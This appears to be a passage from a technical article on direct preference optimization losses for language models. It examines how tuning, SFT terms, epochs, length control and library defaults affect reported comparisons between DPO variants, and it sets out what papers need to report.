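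Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO without its ratio clip, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that this version performed as well as the full algorithm. Schulman and colleagues' unclipped version had done badly, but Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best code-level settings for theirs, so poor tuning may partly explain Schulman and colleagues' worse result.

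### Eight losses under one protocol

The closest equivalent for preference losses is by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They compare four pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, with four pointwise losses, which have a separate term for each response. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise. In ASFT, for example, the preference term is

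$$-\log p_w-\log(1-p_l)$$

where $p$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities.

In the main chat experiments, every run trained the model with SFT on 207,865 UltraChat conversations, then for one epoch on 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs, with a batch size of 128 and gradients clipped at a norm of 2. The plan was to try at least six values of beta and four learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶, for each loss. The chat models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the mathematics models were Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, all from 2023 or 2024. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

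ORPO and ASFT normally combine preference training with an SFT loss and have no beta. To fit them to this protocol, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the SFT loss into a separate earlier stage and multiplied the log-odds by a new beta.

They tested the first change on Llama 3.1 8B, using only UltraFeedback for both stages. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | SFT term in the preference loss | ORPO | ASFT |
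|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Yes | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Fine-tuned | Yes | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| Fine-tuned | No | 24.1 | 16.4 |

DPO scored 23.4 when trained from the fine-tuned model. ORPO therefore scored far below DPO when it included its SFT term, but about the same when the term was removed. ORPO's 0.7-point lead without the term is within the standard errors, and DPO was ahead on Arena-Hard, 17.5 to 15.3.

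The SFT term also provides nearly all of ORPO's protection against policy B, the earlier example in which both responses become much less likely. A developer who followed these scores would drop the term and lose that protection. This could still be right for a single epoch of chat training, but a win rate after one epoch doesn't measure what the term would prevent in a longer run.

The second change also had a large effect. Tuning the new beta, instead of leaving it at 1, raised the win rate of the 8-billion-parameter model by 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. On a summarization task with the 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 7.0 and 43.4 points.

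### How much of the ranking survives tuning

The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B after tuning, again as length-controlled win rates. The last column gives the number of combinations of beta and learning rate in the grids that Gorbatovski and colleagues list.

| Loss | Type | Best run | Mean of best three | Best beta | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.25 | 25.67 | 0.5 | 24 |
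| IPO | Pairwise | 28.18 | 27.07 | 0.001 | 18 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.65 | 26.99 | 1 | 7 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.82 | 26.16 | 0.003 | 18 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.21 | 22.51 | 0.0003 | 36 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.19 | 22.75 | 0.0003 | 24 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.15 | 22.52 | 0.003 | 28 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.82 | 20.26 | 0.1 | 24 |

The best runs of the four pairwise losses are within 1.43 points of each other, which is less than half of what ORPO gained from tuning beta. Their ranking also depends on how runs are summarized, since ORPO is first of the four by best run but last by the mean of the best three runs.

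A spread this small could come from searching over settings. If 24 settings are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.8, about the standard error here, the highest score will be about 1.6 points above the true value on average. A paper that tries 24 settings for its own method and one for DPO can therefore report an advantage of that size even if the two methods are equally good.

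This study didn't tune all the methods equally either. At this model size, it tried only one learning rate for SimPO and three for DPO and IPO. But the pointwise losses got at least as many trials as any pairwise loss, so unequal tuning can't explain why the pointwise losses scored lower.

Differences between methods can also disappear when a task is too easy or too hard. On summarization, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons. On chat with the 3-billion-parameter model, all eight had length-controlled win rates between 10.3% and 11.4%.

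### Identical settings can be different fixes

Tuning beta also changes what IPO's finite target does. At the best beta of 0.001, the target margin of $1/(2\beta)$ is 500 nats. The run had only about 480 updates, and few pairs are likely to have come near 500 nats. The target therefore probably played almost no part in the run, so IPO's best score is poor evidence that a finite target helps.

The shared gradient clip also affects the two losses very differently. At the start of training, a pair's weight is only 0.0015 for DPO at its best beta. By the IPO formula in the paper, the corresponding weight is

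$$2\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}-m\right)=1000$$

With a threshold of 2, clipping probably shortened almost every IPO update and few DPO updates, so the same threshold affected the two losses differently. Adam would remove much of the difference in size, but clipping also prevents batches with large gradients from counting more than others.

### Why pairwise losses scored higher

The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses held up much better than the ranking within each group. In both the 8-billion-parameter model and Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the difference with a permutation test. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and the test counts how many of these give a difference in means at least as large as the observed one.

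For Llama 3.1 8B, of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, only the actual division produced a gap as large as the one observed. This was true on all four metrics, giving a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, for each. That is the smallest value the test can produce, so a gap of one point could give the same p-value as a gap of twenty. The four results are also not independent, because they concern the same eight methods. For the smaller Llama model, two of the four metrics reached 0.014, and the others gave 0.057 and 0.443.

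Stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed only the type of loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested two other ways of scoring a response, from AlphaPO and f-DPO, each in a pairwise and a pointwise loss. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, which need no judge model.

| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
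| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version was ahead each time, but the differences at 7 billion parameters are no larger than the variation between seeds.

Gorbatovski and colleagues base their explanation on the common shift, which generally changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. Pointwise training therefore also pushes the overall level of the scores for each prompt up or down, and they argue that this takes up capacity the model could have used to order difficult pairs. In a toy experiment with very small networks, pointwise losses did worse than pairwise ones at three hidden units but caught up once there were more than four. The toy data had a built-in difference in level between prompts, and without it all the losses did equally well.

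If this is right, the losses that leave the common shift undetermined did better on the benchmark. DPO's loss is the same for policies A and B, while ASFT's preference term for single-token responses at a beta of 1 is 0.94 for A and 6.91 for B. Yet DPO scored 6 points higher than ASFT after tuning.

ASFT's lower score shows that a loss with a less complete objective can score higher. It doesn't show that determining the common shift is a mistake, because ASFT does this by pushing every preferred response toward a probability of 1, which may be too high for many of them. A loss that determined the shift in a better way might avoid the lower score.

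### Training longer and counting length

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2025) divided DPO variants into seven components and tested them separately on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows the average change over four AlpacaEval 2 win rates, which are the raw and length-controlled rates from each of two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B.

| Component | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalized DPO |
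|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +1.76 | – |
| Reference offset mixed with a fixed margin | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Separate scaling for each pair | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Rejection sampling of the training responses | +0.09 | −0.93 |
| Added margin, as in SimPO | −0.74 | −0.51 |
| Squared loss, as in IPO | −1.21 | – |
| SFT loss | – | −2.26 |

The standard errors are about 0.8 points for a length-controlled win rate and 1.5 for a raw one, so most of these changes may be noise. Length normalization has the clearest benefit, but adding it also meant changing beta from 0.01 to 10 and more than tripling the learning rate. Averaging over tokens makes a larger beta necessary, but no run isolates the effect of the higher learning rate.

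A component's apparent value also depends on when it is added to the recipe. RainbowPO combines the first three components in the table. Adding the mixed reference offset to length-normalized DPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.2 points with GPT-4 as judge. Removing it from the complete recipe lowered the win rate by only 1.1 points, and raised it by 0.7 with Llama as judge. The sequence of additions also includes a change to the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, and that change accounts for another 1.1 points.

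The number of passes over the data made an even larger difference.

| Method | One epoch, length-controlled | Three epochs, length-controlled | Three epochs, raw | Three epochs, raw, Llama as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.95 | 43.65 | 43.94 | 58.20 |
| SimPO | 47.96 | 48.40 | 44.57 | 56.46 |
| RainbowPO | 48.08 | 51.66 | 47.92 | 59.69 |

After one epoch, SimPO was 10 points ahead of DPO and level with RainbowPO. After three epochs and further tuning, it led DPO by less than 5 points and trailed RainbowPO by more than 3. A paper could report any of these gaps as the difference between two objectives.

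Part of DPO's gain appeared between two three-epoch runs whose listed settings differ only in the warm-up. The earlier run scored 41.88 and the later one 43.65. Either the warm-up caused the 1.8-point difference, or two nearly identical runs can differ by that much.

The choice of score matters just as much. DPO's answers after three epochs were 24% longer than SimPO's. By raw win rate, the two methods were almost equal with GPT-4 as judge, and DPO was ahead with Llama as judge. SimPO led clearly only in the length-controlled win rate with GPT-4 as judge. That rate is calculated by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then setting the difference to zero. It corrects for length but not for formatting, tone or other features that a judge may favor.

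RainbowPO's comparison also includes ORPO with its SFT term. The chat model scored 22.92 before preference training and 22.91 after one epoch of ORPO. ORPO is 15 points below DPO in this comparison but 1.4 points above it in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuned results.

### How fixes drop out of sight

Naming the loss leaves much of the training setup unspecified. Hugging Face's current DPO trainer lists 15 loss types and lets users combine them. Its example weights DPO at 0.8, a classification loss at 0.2 and the SFT loss at 1.0. If the user supplies no reference model, the trainer uses the initial policy as the reference.

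The meaning of an option can also change between versions. In an older version of the documentation for TRL, the Hugging Face library that contains the trainer, the label-smoothing option switches DPO to the conservative loss. A more recent Hugging Face description ties the same option to robust DPO and the EXO loss. A paper that reports only "label smoothing 0.1" could therefore have used either conservative or robust DPO, which treat wide margins in opposite ways.

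IPO is similarly ambiguous. The older documentation averages its log-probabilities over the response, while Gorbatovski and colleagues sum them. With beta at 0.1, the target for two 200-token responses is about 1,000 nats with averaging and 5 with summing.

Defaults influence baselines too. TRL sets DPO's beta to 0.1 by default, as does PyTorch's *DPOLoss*, which follows TRL's implementation. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO in six combinations of model and task, and 0.1 was the best beta in only one of them. In the others, the best value was between 0.003 and 0.05. A new method with a tuned beta therefore has an advantage over DPO with the default beta, even if its objective is no better.

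Reports on released models disclose some of these choices but don't always measure their effects. The Ministral 3 and Llama 3 reports both name the changes made to DPO, but the Llama 3 report gives no figures for what each change contributed. The Olmo 3 report gives the gain from each training stage, but the gain at the DPO stage combines the effects of the data, the loss and the training settings, so it can't show that the loss was responsible.

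### A mask that openly changes the objective

Some papers are explicit about what their fix does. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, leave the most common tokens out of the DPO margin and state that this "deliberately changes the objective." They count tokens in 4,000 training pairs and give zero weight to every type that makes up more than 0.2% of the total:

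$$m=\sum_t w(y_{w,t})\,a_{w,t}-\sum_t w(y_{l,t})\,a_{l,t}$$

Here $a$ is a token's log-probability change from the reference model, and $w$ is 0 for common tokens and 1 for all others. The masked tokens remain in the model's input.

For Llama 3, the mask covers 50 token types, including "the", commas and line breaks. They make up 36% of the tokens in held-out responses and 47% of the overlap between preferred and dispreferred responses. Masking them made the gradients of the two responses less similar at every checkpoint tested, which should reduce gradient entanglement.

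The new loss keeps both of DPO's flaws. An infinite margin on the unmasked tokens is still optimal, and changing both responses' total log-probabilities on those tokens by the same amount still leaves the loss unchanged. The new loss also no longer directly constrains the masked tokens, so more policies minimize it than minimize DPO's loss.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the mask raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 50.43% to 53.06%. Masking 50 random token types gave 50.18%, so the choice of tokens matters. But the result is sensitive to the threshold. Masking about 25 types gave 48.15% and masking about 100 gave 42.70%, both below plain DPO. The thresholds were compared on the same benchmark as the main result, so the gain at the best threshold is less secure than it looks.

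The published list for Llama 3 also includes an end-of-text marker, the kind of token that Llama 3's developers masked to prevent faulty endings. Saini and colleagues did not test masking this marker alone, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

### What a paper has to report

Developers can fairly reply that a fix is part of the method. ORPO includes an SFT term by design, and no loss can train a model without a learning rate and an optimizer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats PPO's implementation as part of the algorithm. Comparing complete recipes can show someone choosing between them which one produces the better model.

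This reply is right, but it changes the claim. The evidence then favors a recipe at a certain budget, not an objective. A paper that wants to credit the objective has to report more:

- **The full loss.** This includes every term and its weight, any masks, whether log-probabilities are summed or averaged, and the library version. Gradient clipping, warm-up and the number of epochs belong with it.
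- **Results without the fix, after tuning again.** ORPO's best learning rate from a fine-tuned start was 0.000001 with the SFT term and half that without it. Removing a fix and keeping the old settings can make the fix look more necessary than it is.
- **Equal tuning of the baselines.** Each method should get a similar number of trials, on prompts that are not in the final test. If the best value is at the edge of the grid, the grid is too small. Saini and colleagues tried three values of beta for DPO and selected the lowest, 0.01, while Gorbatovski and colleagues' best value for a similar model was 0.003.
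- **Absolute log-probabilities.** A paper should give them for both responses, before and after training, so that readers can see any common shift.

The last item takes the least work to report. Hugging Face's trainer already logs the average log-probability of preferred and dispreferred responses during training, so anyone who uses it can report both without another run. Saini and colleagues present their mask as a response to gradient entanglement, which can make preferred responses less likely, but they don't report those responses' log-probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the mask prevented the decline.
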